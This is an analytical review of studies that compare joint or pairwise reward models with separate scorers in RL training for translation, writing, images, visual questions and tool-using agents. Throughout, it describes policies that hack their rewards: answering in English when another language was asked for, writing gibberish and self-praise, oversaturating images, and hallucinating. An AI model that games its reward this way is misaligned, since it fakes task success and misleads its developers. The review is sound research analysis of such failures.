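The policies trained with the Bradley–Terry model and the separate generative scorer tended to write English when the target was another language. Yang and colleagues conclude that such scorers do not reliably distinguish failures to follow the instruction, such as using the wrong language, from differences in translation quality. They say GRRM prevents this exploit by penalising output in the wrong language.

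Results in the other directions fit this description, since the damage appears only when the target isn't English.

| Test | Before GRPO | GRRM | Bradley–Terry | Separate generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 76.80 | 87.91 | 76.99 | 45.54 |
| English to Chinese, challenge set | 74.30 | 84.36 | 66.91 | 46.42 |
| Chinese to English | 85.50 | 89.85 | 88.86 | 89.01 |
| Chinese to English, challenge set | 80.76 | 87.30 | 85.60 | 84.25 |

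Both policies improved at translating Chinese into English. Training against the separate generative scorer therefore helped when English was the right language, although the scorer was poor at ranking translations in the offline tests.

Yang and colleagues call both failures catastrophic, but the two differ greatly in size. The Bradley–Terry policy ended 0.8 points below its starting score on the seven languages and 0.2 points above it on ordinary English-to-Chinese text. Its only large loss was 7.4 points on the English-to-Chinese challenge set. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan count a policy as reward hacking only if it ends up worse than it began. By that definition, the generative scorer's policy clearly hacked its reward, while the Bradley–Terry policy only just qualifies on the seven languages.

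A policy can learn an exploit even if its average score barely changes. If English answers score zero and all other answers match the GRRM policy's average score, the Bradley–Terry policy would be answering in English about 23% of the time on the seven languages, and the generative scorer's policy about 90% of the time. These estimates are rough, but they show how a policy could improve most of its translations and still end up with a lower average.

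### What the reward curves show

Yang and colleagues also plotted the rewards from the two generative scorers during training, on a common scale from 0 to 1. The separate scorer's rewards rose quickly and levelled off near the maximum, while GRRM's rose gradually and kept fluctuating below it. The researchers take the early plateau as a sign of reward hacking and score saturation, and GRRM's curve as a sign that its scores remained informative.

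The policy's reward from the separate scorer was close to its maximum, but the outside judge gave it a score of 8.15. This is strong evidence that the policy was exploiting the scorer rather than translating very well. The reward curve alone would look the same in either case.

Saturation can't have caused the collapse by itself, however, because tied groups leave the policy unchanged. If every group had tied from the start, the judge score would have stayed near 65.71. It fell to 8.15, so the scorer must often have scored English answers higher than answers in the right language. Saturation could then have made the damage permanent, because a group of four English answers with top scores is tied and can't move the policy back.

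The experiment therefore supports the claim about reward hacking more than the claim that ties leave the policy with nothing to learn. The two problems need different remedies, because finer scores would break ties but wouldn't help if the scorer still rated English higher.

GRRM's curve is weaker evidence because GRRM spreads its scores within each group, which keeps the average below the maximum even when every translation is good. If it gives four excellent translations 10, 8, 7 and 6, the average is 0.775 on the common scale. Hugging Face's *Model Card for Qwen2.5-7B-GRRM (Group Relative Reward Model)* also warns against comparing the model's scores across different inputs. The curve would be expected to stay below the maximum whether or not the policy was exploiting GRRM, so evidence that the policy truly improved has to come from outside evaluation.

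### Single runs and later evaluations

Yang and colleagues report no repeated training runs with different random seeds. The evaluation commands in their released code specify four runs, but these only repeat the testing of a finished model. The collapse to 8.15 is far too large to dismiss as chance, and it happened again when they trained a different policy. Differences of one or two points between rewards are much less certain, since another training run might reverse them.

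The gpt-oss-120b score for the GRRM policy on the seven languages may be a copying error. The paper reports 83.86 from both gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1-0528, which judged the main results. DeepSeek-R1's scores for the individual languages do average 83.86, but the two judges' scores for this policy differ by 0.1 to 2.4 points on each of the other four tests. GRRM's lead over BLEURT on the seven languages is only 1.86 points, and a corrected score might change it. On the other four tests, GRRM led BLEURT by 1.6 to 4.0 points.

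There is much better evidence that training with GRRM improved the policy. The policy's DeepSeek-R1 score rose by between 12.7 and 19.3 points in each of the seven languages. The revised paper adds results from MetricX-24, which estimates translation errors on a scale from 0 to 25 (lower is better). The policy's error score on the seven languages fell from 6.02 to 3.41. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose chat version of the base model, directly with GRRM, and its gpt-oss-120b score rose from 70.84 to 82.44. These measures do not share GRRM's training labels, which came from Gemini, so the policy is unlikely to have merely exploited GRRM.

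The revision also includes an analysis of the policy's written reasoning. In one published example, the policy identifies "The grass is always greener on the other side" as an idiom and rejects a literal translation in favour of a Chinese proverb about another mountain looking higher. In another, it identifies a Chinese slang phrase as a way of accusing introverts of pretending to be extroverts.

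The reasoning analysis and the additional judges support the claim that GRRM's policy translates well. They can't show that joint scoring was responsible, because they don't cover policies trained on the rival rewards. A policy trained with BLEURT or the Bradley–Terry model might reason just as well about the same idioms.

### Differences between the scorers

The separate generative scorer is a poor representative of separate scoring. Its average ranking accuracy in the offline tests was 48.56%, compared with 64.38% for GRRM and 40.04% for random scores. A separate scorer about as accurate as GRRM might not have led to the same collapse.

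GRRM also learned from joint labels, and the other scorer from separate ones. In the reinforcement learning stage, GRRM earned rewards for getting the order and the gaps between scores right, while the separate scorer earned them for matching each target score. The experiment can't isolate the effect of how many translations a scorer sees at once, because the labels and the training formula change too.

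The Bradley–Terry model avoids one of these differences, since it was also trained on joint labels. It ranked translations almost as accurately as GRRM, and its policy did far less badly than the separate generative scorer's. But the Bradley–Terry model writes no analysis, so any advantage GRRM has over it could come from GRRM's written reasoning as well as from joint scoring.

### A policy that translates without reasoning

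Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a policy that translates directly, without reasoning first. These are its gpt-oss-120b scores from English into the seven languages:

| Reward | Judge score |
|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 75.33 |
| GRRM | 78.88 |
| Bradley–Terry model | 78.21 |
| BLEURT | 77.49 |
| Separate generative scorer | 7.13 |

The Bradley–Terry policy no longer failed. It came within 0.7 points of the GRRM policy on the seven languages and scored slightly higher on ordinary English-to-Chinese text (85.44 against 85.19). GRRM's clearest lead was 2.5 points on the Chinese-to-English challenge set. A reward model that scores each translation separately can therefore train a multilingual policy about as well as GRRM, at least in this setting.

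The separate generative scorer failed as badly as before, and Yang and colleagues conclude that its vulnerability comes from the reward model rather than the kind of policy. That conclusion is reasonable for this scorer, but it doesn't extend to the Bradley–Terry model, whose results depended heavily on the policy.

The two policies differed in more than reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned the direct policy on all ten languages, because after fine-tuning on Chinese and English alone it failed to generalise to the others during GRPO. They also set the stabiliser's strength to 1.0 instead of 0.1. Either change could have protected the Bradley–Terry run.

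The fine-tuning data are a plausible cause. A policy fine-tuned only on Chinese and English may often write one of them when asked for German or Dutch, which gives a flawed reward more English answers to reinforce. Another result fits this explanation. When the researchers trained the reasoning policy with GRRM on only Chinese–English examples, its score on the seven languages still rose from 65.71 to 79.18. That is about three-quarters of the gain from training on all ten languages, so much of the improvement did not require GRPO training in the languages tested. Part of it may have come from the policy using the requested language more reliably.

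### Separate scorers that did not collapse

BLEURT scores one translation at a time and still raised the reasoning policy to 82.00. Unlike the other scorers, it compares each translation with a human one in the right language. An English answer has little in common with a German reference, so switching to English lowers the reward. After training with the separate generative scorer, the policy's BLEURT score on the seven languages fell from 57.14 to 27.53.

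This result supports part of the argument for GRRM, since it suggests that a scorer benefits from having something to compare a translation with. But that doesn't have to be another output from the policy. A human reference is also more dependable than other outputs, which may all share the same mistake. GRRM's practical advantage is that it needs no references, which let the researchers train on new combinations of source sentences and target languages. This raised DeepSeek-R1's score on the Chinese-to-English challenge set from 85.90 to 88.58.

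A reference isn't always necessary, however. Training the direct policy with the Bradley–Terry model, without a reference, raised the policy's score on the seven languages by 2.9 points.

### Wrong-language exploits in other studies

Other translation researchers have encountered the same exploit and fixed it without joint scoring. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained policies with MetricX, which scored each translation against its source sentence. MetricX does not check which language a translation is in, so a policy can earn high rewards by writing in the wrong one. In one example, a Korean translation scored −2.36 on a scale from −25 to 0 although the target was Chinese. MetricX can also give a perfect score to an output that merely repeats the source, and some policies learned to do this.

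Their solution starts with a program that identifies the language of each translation. If the language is wrong, the reward is −25, the worst possible score. If it is right, the reward combines the MetricX score with a measure of how well the translation's words match the source's, which discourages additions and omissions. A policy with 8 billion parameters trained on this reward improved its average score from a Gemini judge, across more than 1,400 language directions, from 57.25 to 67.03. These scores included a penalty for answers in the wrong language.

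*Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) uses a similar language check with two quality metrics in GRPO training across 192 translation directions.

The starting policy also mattered in *MO-GRPO* (2025), a paper on combining several rewards. GRPO improved English-to-Chinese translation with a Qwen policy but led a Llama policy to exploit one of its two rewards. The share of the Llama policy's outputs not in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7%. Adding a penalty for the wrong language cut that share to 1.2%.

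GRRM may have avoided the exploit partly because its prompt names the target language. The example prompt that Yang and colleagues published with their code identifies the source as English and the candidates as Chinese. In this kind of training, a metric such as MetricX receives only the source and the translation, so its input doesn't specify which language the user wanted. This advantage is separate from that of comparing translations, because a scorer can be given the target language and still score each translation on its own.

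Yang and colleagues did not test their separate scorers with a language check, which might have removed most of GRRM's lead. Chinese-to-English translation gives some idea of the lead that would remain, because English is the correct output language there. On ordinary text, the judge scored the GRRM policy 0.8 points above the policy trained with the separate generative scorer and 1.0 above the Bradley–Terry policy. On the challenge set, the leads were 3.1 and 1.7 points.

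These small leads come from single runs, and BLEURT scored the GRRM policy slightly lower than both rival policies on both sets. Yang and colleagues consider BLEURT less reliable on difficult sentences, so it is fair to give the judge more weight on the challenge set. On ordinary text, the results don't establish that training with GRRM produces better English translations than training with either separate scorer.

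## Training experiments in writing, images, agents and visual questions

A program can detect a translation in the wrong language but not a dull story, an ugly picture or a bad travel plan, so training for writing, image and planning tasks depends more heavily on the reward model. Four teams trained policies for tasks like these, using comparative scores in some runs and separate scores in others, and each found that comparative scores produced the better policy. Under separate scoring, the writing and image experiments showed reward hacking, while the agent and visual-question experiments mainly showed failed runs or weak gains. In all four experiments, the comparative and separate runs also differed in other ways.

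### Creative writing

Jia and colleagues trained two policies, mainly on Chinese writing prompts. One started as Qwen3-32B-Base, a language model without instruction training, and the other as an in-house model they had already fine-tuned for writing. They trained one version of each policy with GRPO, using separate scores from a discriminative reward model, and another with BRPO, using their pairwise judge.

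The table shows scores on WritingBench, a public benchmark, and on an in-house test of 211 prompts. For the in-house test, the researchers trained another reward model on human preferences between earlier responses to the same prompts, and found that its scores agreed closely with human judgements.

| Starting model | Training reward | In-house test | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base | None | 1.23 | 6.89 |
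| Qwen3-32B-Base | Separate scores | 2.83 | 8.87 |
| Qwen3-32B-Base | Pairwise judge | 3.84 | 8.29 |
| Fine-tuned model | None | 3.31 | 8.56 |
| Fine-tuned model | Separate scores | 3.69 | 8.77 |
| Fine-tuned model | Pairwise judge | 3.93 | 8.68 |

The base model trained on separate scores began producing gibberish early in training, and much of its output became unreadable. It still had the highest WritingBench score in the table, so a developer relying on that benchmark would have chosen the worst of the four trained policies. The in-house evaluator, which also scores one text at a time, penalised it. This shows that a separate scorer can detect this exploit if its training data suit the task.

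Jia and colleagues also measured over-explanation, the habit of ending a text with a passage about how well it meets the request. The base model trained on separate scores wrote texts with a mean length of 1,872, of which 417 (22%) was explanation. With the pairwise judge, the mean length was 1,292, of which 58 (4%) was explanation. The fine-tuned model averaged 1,251 before reinforcement learning, including 125 of explanation. These figures are good evidence of a specific exploit because they don't depend on another model's ratings of quality.

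Separate scoring did much less harm to the fine-tuned model. Its in-house score rose from 3.31 to 3.69, and the pairwise judge's lead shrank from 1.01 points to 0.24. In a human comparison on 166 prompts, the pairwise-trained version beat the version trained on separate scores 28 times, lost 18 times and tied 120 times. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur almost one time in five. Against the fine-tuned model itself, the pairwise-trained version won 47 times and lost 13, a clear improvement. As in the translation experiment, the harm from separate scoring depended on the policy's starting point.

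The pairwise judge was also the less accurate of the two reward models. On a test of cultural and creative writing, it picked the preferred text in 57.5% of pairs, compared with 64.7% for the separate scorer. On everyday writing such as messages and social media posts, the figures were 54.8% and 62.8%. The separate scorer was trained on about 200,000 preference pairs, and the pairwise judge on about 10,000 that the researchers had selected with help from a separate scorer. They stopped training the judge early because by then they were discarding over 95% of its training prompts as too easy or too hard.

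Better ranking accuracy therefore can't explain why the pairwise judge trained the better policy, but several other differences could. The judge writes a critique before scoring. BRPO uses only +1 and −1 as advantages and filters out one-sided groups. Jia and colleagues designed that filter partly to stop the policy from copying superficial features that the judge scores highly. They did not try BRPO with the separate scorer, although its scores could have determined the winner of each comparison. The judge also reads only two texts at a time, so the experiment doesn't test scoring a whole group together.

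### Do BRPO's advantages average zero?

Jia and colleagues state that BRPO's advantages need no normalisation because their expected value is zero. With one vote per comparison, this is nearly right. If text A beats text B when B is the reference, B should lose when A is the reference, and the +1 and −1 cancel. Ties break the symmetry slightly because they count as −1.

The claim fails when the judge votes more than once, because a text must then win every vote to earn +1. Suppose the judge prefers A to B with probability p in each of two independent votes. A wins both votes with probability p², and B wins both with probability (1 − p)². Averaged over which text serves as the reference, the advantage is

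p² + (1 − p)² − 1 = −2p(1 − p).

This is −0.5 when the judge has no preference, −0.18 when p is 0.9, and zero only when the judge is perfectly consistent.

A negative average advantage doesn't push training in the wrong direction if the offset is the same for every text, because the offset then cancels over many samples and only adds noise. However, the rule for two votes also favours texts that win decisively over texts that win by uncertain verdicts. Giving split votes an advantage of 0 would restore the zero average, but Jia and colleagues leave this option for future work.

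The main runs used one vote, so this flaw doesn't affect their results. A version with two votes raised the base model's in-house score only from 3.84 to 3.86.

### Image generation

Wang and colleagues, who developed Pref-GRPO, trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts. Three runs scored each image separately. One used HPSv2, a reward model trained on human preferences between images. Another combined HPSv2 with CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a text. The third used UnifiedReward, a general reward model for images and video. A fourth run used win rates from a judge that compared images in pairs.

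HPSv2's rewards kept rising during training, but around step 160 the images became severely oversaturated. UnifiedReward's scores also rose, while the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. Adding CLIP to HPSv2 reduced the oversaturation but did not eliminate it. The researchers saw neither problem in the run with win rates.

The first three columns of scores below measure how faithfully the images follow their prompts. The last is an automatic rating of visual appeal.

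| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | T2I-CompBench | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 48.17 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 59.31 | 46.77 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.81 | 64.85 | 49.18 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.62 | 67.28 | 50.20 | 6.31 |
| Pairwise win rate | 69.46 | 70.53 | 51.85 | 6.52 |

HPSv2 provides the clearest case of reward hacking in the four experiments. The reward rose while the policy's scores on all three prompt-following benchmarks fell below where they started, which meets even the strict definition that Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan use. The aesthetic score and the paper's other three automatic measures of image quality did not detect the problem, since they also rose.

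The case against UnifiedReward is weaker. The policy trained with it improved on every benchmark in the table, and the only evidence for the dark style is sample images, with no measurement of brightness or count of human complaints. The policy may have learned an exploit while also getting better at following prompts.

Training with win rates scored 5.84 points higher than training with UnifiedReward on UniGenBench, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues built with the same software that generated the training prompts. On the two outside benchmarks, it scored 3.25 and 1.65 points higher. Gemini-2.5-Pro graded UniGenBench by checking specific details in each image, and its judgments matched the majority of five human annotators on 83% of 400 such checks.

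The experiment's main confound is that the pairwise judge, UnifiedReward-Think, was a different model from all three separate scorers. It generates written reasoning before choosing. The largest gains over UnifiedReward were in rendering written text, from 34.44 to 47.13, and in prompts that require logical reasoning, from 32.05 to 44.09. A judge that interprets prompts more accurately would produce gains in these areas even if it scored each image separately. Reducing the drift towards dark images did not require a different judge, since converting UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates also reduced it.

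Wang and colleagues tested the method's tolerance of errors by reversing 10% of the pairwise verdicts at random. The UniGenBench score dropped from 69.46 to 67.92, still above every run that scored outputs separately. This shows that the method copes well with random mistakes. But a policy exploits consistent mistakes, so reversing verdicts in favour of dark images, for example, would have tested resistance to reward hacking more directly.

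The extra judging added little time to each training step. For groups of eight, with each pair judged once, the time spent on rewards rose from 3 to 7 seconds per step. For groups of 16, it rose from 5 to 22 seconds.

### Questions about images and video

Yang and colleagues used their discriminative scorer, which processes a group of responses in one pass, to train Molmo2-4B, a vision-language model, on 50,000 open-ended prompts. Training ran for 500 steps, with four responses per prompt. For comparison, they trained the same model with a Bradley–Terry reward model that scored each response separately.

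| Training reward | WildVision | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 92.4 | 3.98 |
| Joint scores | 60.2 | 97.0 | 4.25 |
| Separate scores | 55.8 | 91.6 | 4.17 |

GPT-4 graded the responses in all three tests. WildVision measures win rate as a percentage, LLaVA-Bench measures overall quality, and MMHal measures how well responses avoid inventing details, on a scale from 0 to 6. Joint scoring also preserved performance on 24 standard benchmarks with short or multiple-choice answers, while separate scoring lowered it on several of them.

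Separate scoring produced weak gains here, not reward hacking. Results on WildVision and MMHal improved slightly, and the LLaVA-Bench score fell by less than a point. Yang and colleagues describe four attempts to train with separate scores in the paper's appendix. The table above uses the most stable one, and the evidence for hacking comes from the others. Two of the runs use LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole language model. A higher rank means more added parameters.

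| Parameters trained | Learning rate | KL penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 | Stable, with small gains |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 | Repeated exclamation marks for every input |
| Full language model | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 | Hallucination rate rose from 39.6% to 52.1% |
| Full language model | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 | Hallucination rate 38.5%, WildVision 53.4 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the second and third outcomes to reward hacking. Both policies clearly became worse, but the paper doesn't report how the reward model scored their outputs. If strings of exclamation marks scored high, the policy was exploiting the reward model; if they scored low, training had become unstable. Reward hacking is a plausible explanation for the rise in hallucinations, since invented details can make a response look more thorough, but confirming it would also require evidence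 that the reward went up.

The main confound is that the runs used different settings. The joint run trained the full language model with a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and a KL penalty, which discourages moving away from the original model, of 0.05. Its learning rate was at least twice that of any separate run, which normally makes training less stable. But its KL penalty was two and a half times as strong as in the two runs that collapsed. The stable run with separate scores trained far fewer parameters, which could explain its small gains. One run of each method with identical settings would have been more informative than four attempts with different ones.

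The two reward models also differed in accuracy. In the offline tests, joint scoring led by 11 points on this base model but by only two on Qwen3-VL-4B. Yang and colleagues did not train a policy with the more closely matched Qwen3-VL-4B pair. A more accurate separate scorer might have produced larger gains.

They also report that the joint scorer's average validation reward rose steadily while the separate scorer's stayed flat. The joint scorer's rise is poor evidence of quality, because its training loss depends only on the differences between scores within a group. The GPT-4 grades are much better evidence that the jointly trained policy improved.

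### Agents that plan trips and research reports

Zhang and colleagues developed ArenaRL to train agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps. Their agents planned trips using map, flight and train searches, or wrote research reports based on web searches. The researchers first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on example runs, then used either GRPO with separate scores or ArenaRL with ranks from a seeded tournament. The large language model Qwen3-Max was the judge in both cases.

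For evaluation, Qwen3-Max and Claude 4 Sonnet compared each agent's work with runs from strong closed models, and the researchers averaged the two win rates. On travel planning, the average was 16.4% before reinforcement learning, 16.4% after GRPO and 41.8% after ArenaRL. On research reports, it was 16.7% before reinforcement learning, 25.2% after GRPO and 64.3% after ArenaRL.

The research figures exclude tasks on which the agent produced no valid answer, often because its searches and reasoning exceeded the model's context limit. The agent gave valid answers on 32% of tasks before reinforcement learning, 17% after GRPO and 99% after ArenaRL. GRPO's 25.2% win rate, an apparent improvement from 16.7%, therefore covers only 17 of every 100 tasks. If missing answers count as losses, the win rate fell from about 5% to 4% under GRPO, while ArenaRL reached 64%.

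Zhang and colleagues suggest that scoring outputs separately may reward length. This would be a real exploit, since a policy that learned to write increasingly long outputs could run out of context. But they don't report the policy's output lengths or rewards during training, and the low rate of valid answers could have other causes.

ArenaRL also let its judge read the agent's reasoning and tool calls as well as the final answer, whereas the judge for GRPO read only the answer. ArenaRL's judge could therefore reward a sensible search or penalise a pointless one. The original experiment doesn't show whether ArenaRL's lead came from the tournament or from this extra material.

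Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) provide a closer comparison in *ArenaFlow*. They trained Qwen3-8B with the reward methods from Writing-Zero and Pref-GRPO, using the same judge as for GRPO and showing it only final answers. They also tested ArenaRL without the initial training on example runs, and their own method, ArenaFlow, which builds on ArenaRL.

| Method | Judge reads | Travel win rate | Research win rate | Valid research answers |
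|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, separate scores | Answer | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% |
| BRPO, one reference | Answer | 25.8% | 40.1% | 88% |
| Pref-GRPO, all pairs | Answer | 32.2% | 47.3% | 96% |
| ArenaRL | Answer and process | 35.9% | 54.7% | 99% |
| ArenaFlow | Answer and process | 55.4% | 69.1% | 99% |

Comparing only final answers doubled GRPO's travel score and raised the share of valid research answers from 17% to 96%, so most of ArenaRL's lead over GRPO can't come from the judge reading the process. This is the strongest evidence from the four experiments that comparative scoring itself helps, because the judge, the starting policy and the material judged were the same.

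However, the comparison did not equalise compute. For eight groups of 16 attempts, GRPO needed 128 judge calls and 0.29 million tokens. Comparing all pairs needed 960 calls and about 13 times as many tokens (3.87 million). Averaging several separate scores for each attempt would have reduced the noise in GRPO's rewards, but the researchers did not try this.

ArenaFlow's larger gains are weak evidence about joint scoring, because its judge also does two other things after each comparison. It identifies the steps that decided the result, so that training can reinforce them more strongly, and it extracts strategies that the agent can reuse on later tasks. The travel score was 55.4% with the full method, 41.2% without the stored strategies, and 48.6% without the extra reinforcement.

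Using Qwen3-Max as both training judge and evaluator could have inflated the results, since a policy might learn that model's particular preferences. In the ArenaRL study, automatic evaluations agreed with human ones 73.9% of the time, but this doesn't rule out errors that favour the trained policy. Two results from the ArenaFlow study address the problem more directly. When GPT-5 replaced Qwen3-Max as the training judge, ArenaFlow's travel score rose slightly to 56.8%, even though neither evaluator had been used in training. On a separate set of 100 research tasks graded by Gemini-2.5-Pro, the policies trained with GRPO, Pref-GRPO, ArenaRL and ArenaFlow scored 28.6, 34.1, 37.6 and 43.2, the same ranking as in the original evaluation.

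ArenaRL also scored higher on ordinary writing tasks, averaging 80.3 compared with 73.6 for GRPO and 72.2 before reinforcement learning. Six of the ten scores in that average come from WritingBench, the benchmark on which Jia and colleagues' unreadable policy got its highest score. The other four come from different benchmarks. ArenaRL led GRPO by 7 to 9 points on three of them and was level with it on the fourth, which tests open-ended question answering.

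### Reward hacking, collapse and weak gains

For each run that scored outputs separately, the table shows whether the reward rose while quality stalled or fell, the pattern that indicates reward hacking.

| Run with separate scores | Training reward | Outside evidence | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, from the base model | Not reported | Unreadable text, long self-praise | Very likely |
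| Images, HPSv2 | Rose | Three benchmarks fell below their starting scores | Shown |
| Images, UnifiedReward | Rose | Sample images became darker, benchmarks improved | Partly shown |
| Visual questions, stable run | Flat | Small gains and losses | Not shown |
| Visual questions, two failed runs | Not reported | Exclamation marks, more hallucination | Plausible |
| Agents, GRPO | Not reported | No travel gain, fewer valid research answers | Not shown |

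The definition also matters for Jia and colleagues' policy from the base model. Despite its gibberish, the policy would not count as hacking under Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's definition, because its in-house score was more than twice that of the untrained model. The untrained model had no instruction training, so its score was easy to beat.

None of the comparatively trained policies showed a similar failure, but training may have ended before they found an exploit. The oversaturated images appeared around step 160, while the ArenaFlow runs lasted only 120 steps, although the tasks are too different for step counts to correspond exactly. To tell whether comparative scoring prevents reward hacking or only delays it, researchers would have to continue training well past the point where separate scores fail, with an outside evaluator checking the outputs throughout.

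## Separating joint scoring from ranking, reasoning and better training data

In most training experiments so far, the comparative run changed several things at once: the judge saw other outputs, its scores became ranks or wins, it reasoned in writing, and it had learned from different data. A few studies vary these one or two at a time. They suggest that ranks alone help a little, that comparing outputs with fixed examples works about as well as comparing them with one another, and that a judge trained on comparisons can score outputs separately with little loss of accuracy.

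### Ranks without a joint scorer

Niu and colleagues tested ranks and then joint scoring on writing tasks. They trained a policy with 1.7 billion parameters, once on scores from each of two existing discriminative reward models, Skywork and URM. They then repeated both runs with one change, replacing the scores in each group with their ranks. A final run used their joint Ranking Reward Model, which predicts the order of the outputs in a group directly.

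| Training reward | WritingBench |
|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned policy) | 70.90 |
| Skywork, scores | 72.88 |
| Skywork, ranks | 73.64 |
| URM, scores | 73.12 |
| URM, ranks | 74.71 |
| Ranking Reward Model | 81.33 |

Using ranks added 0.76 points with Skywork and 1.59 with URM. The judge stayed the same in these comparisons, so the gain must come from the even spacing of the rewards. The joint model scored 6.62 points above the better of the two rank-based runs.

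That second step is much larger but harder to interpret. Niu and colleagues generated responses to 10,000 prompts with language models of various sizes and trained the joint model on rankings of those responses, while Skywork and URM were trained on other data. The study includes no independent scorer trained on the same rankings. WritingBench is also the benchmark on which Jia and colleagues' unreadable policy got its highest score, so a rise of more than 10 points over the starting policy needs support from a second evaluator.

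A control experiment on maths problems shows that little of a ranking's benefit may depend on judging the quality of answers. In this setup, the ranks only add a small bonus to the score for correctness. Niu and colleagues replaced the joint model's order with a random one, but still placed every correct answer above every incorrect one. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 36.3% with ordinary GRPO, 37.5% with random ranks and 38.0% with the joint model. Random ranks therefore produced about 70% of the joint model's gain over ordinary GRPO.

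The likely reason is the rule that stops a correct answer's advantage from falling below −0.001. When every answer in a group is correct, ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from the group. With random ranks, some answers receive a positive advantage and the rest receive almost none, so training reinforces correct answers overall. Larger groups, which tie less often, had a similar effect. With eight answers per prompt, the ranking method scored 55.3% across eight benchmarks, compared with 54.3% for GRPO, but with 16 answers both scored 55.4%.

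### Comparing outputs with fixed examples

*RRC* compares ways of turning a generative judge's verdicts into rewards. It trains a discriminative and a generative reward model from the same Llama model, using the same 40,500 preference labels. The generative model had some extra information because it also learned from people's written explanations of those labels.

The baseline method for the generative judge already involves a comparison. The judge reads an output next to one reference output from the current policy, and the reward is the probability it assigns to the verdict that the output is better. *RRC* replaces this probability with a count of wins, in one of two ways:

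- **Wins within the group.** The judge compares every pair of outputs in the group, much as in Pref-GRPO.
- **Wins against anchors.** The judge compares each output with eight fixed outputs, called anchors, which a reference policy wrote before training.

The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter policy that reasons before answering. AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench test open-ended chat, and MATH-500 tests maths.

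| Training reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned policy) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| Discriminative scores | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Generative, probability | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Generative, wins within the group | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Generative, wins against anchors | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 |

When its probabilities were used, the generative judge did better than the discriminative model on AlpacaEval 2 and slightly worse on the other two tests. Counting its wins instead raised all three results by roughly 3 to 10 points.

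The researchers attribute the weak baseline to the probabilities. By the time the judge finishes its written reasoning, the verdict is nearly certain, so the probability is a poor measure of how much better an output is. In a related test with a generative model that rated single outputs, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9. Removing the reasoning did not solve the problem, since the AlpacaEval 2 score was then 35.1.

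Extra judge calls don't explain the gain either. With smaller reward models, the researchers gave the baseline as many judge calls as the win-counting methods. The baseline scored 32.8 on AlpacaEval 2 with repeated votes from the judge and 30.1 with the judge's probabilities averaged. Counting wins within the group scored 36.4, and counting wins against anchors scored 35.8. Repeating the same comparison makes the verdict steadier, while comparing an output with several different opponents measures its quality on a finer scale.

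The anchor result matters most for the case for joint scoring, because the policy did at least as well even though the judge never compared the outputs in a group with one another. Anchors required more comparisons in these runs (64 per prompt, against 28 for all pairs in a group of eight), so their small lead doesn't prove that they are better. But the result suggests that much of the benefit comes from comparing an output with something, not necessarily with the rest of its group.

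Unlike group-relative rewards, fixed anchors also prevent an output from gaining reward by lowering the scores of other outputs, and they let the average reward rise as the policy improves. But once the policy learns to beat all eight anchors, every output receives the same reward, so developers would need to replace the anchors with stronger ones.

*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) also points towards fixed comparisons. It reports much less reward hacking in a 70-billion-parameter policy trained with a pairwise reward model. It attributes this mainly to comparing the policy's outputs with ground-truth answers, which are more dependable than other outputs from the same policy.

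*RRC* can't show whether either way of counting wins prevents over-optimisation. The researchers saved the policy every 100 steps and reported only the version that did best on a validation set, so a run that peaked and then collapsed could look as good as one that stayed stable.

### Training on comparisons, scoring separately

Song and colleagues used comparisons to train a generative judge that scores each output alone. Their method, IRPM, needs only pairs in which people have marked one output as better:

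1. The judge writes four assessments of the better output and four of the worse one, each ending in a score. It never sees both outputs together.
2. An assessment of the better output earns +1 if its score is above the average score of the worse output, and −1 otherwise. Assessments of the worse output earn +1 for scoring below the better output's average.
3. For pairs with a strong human preference, the gap must exceed a set margin.
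4. GRPO reinforces the assessments that earned more than others of the same output.

If the four scores for the better output are 9, 8, 7 and 6, and the worse output averages 6, the first three assessments earn +1 and the last earns −1. The judge learns a scale on which better outputs tend to score higher, and no one has to score outputs individually.

The researchers compared IRPM with two other judges trained from the same 32-billion-parameter model on the same 21,000 pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

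| Judge | Outputs read together | Written assessment | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 1 | No | 74.3 | 68.9 | 71.6 |
| IRPM | 1 | Yes | 79.6 | 74.6 | 77.1 |
| Pairwise generative | 2 | Yes | 84.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 |

Reading both outputs together added only 0.6 points on average. It helped on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle changes in content, and hurt on JudgeBench, which contains difficult reasoning and coding problems. The two judges that read one output at a time differed from each other by 5.5 points.

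Written reasoning explains part of that gap. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter version, removing the written critique lowered average accuracy from 74.0% to 71.6%. Leaving out training pairs with weak human preferences had an effect of similar size, raising accuracy from 70.7% to 72.9%. Reasoning and cleaner data each made more difference in these tests than viewing outputs side by side did.

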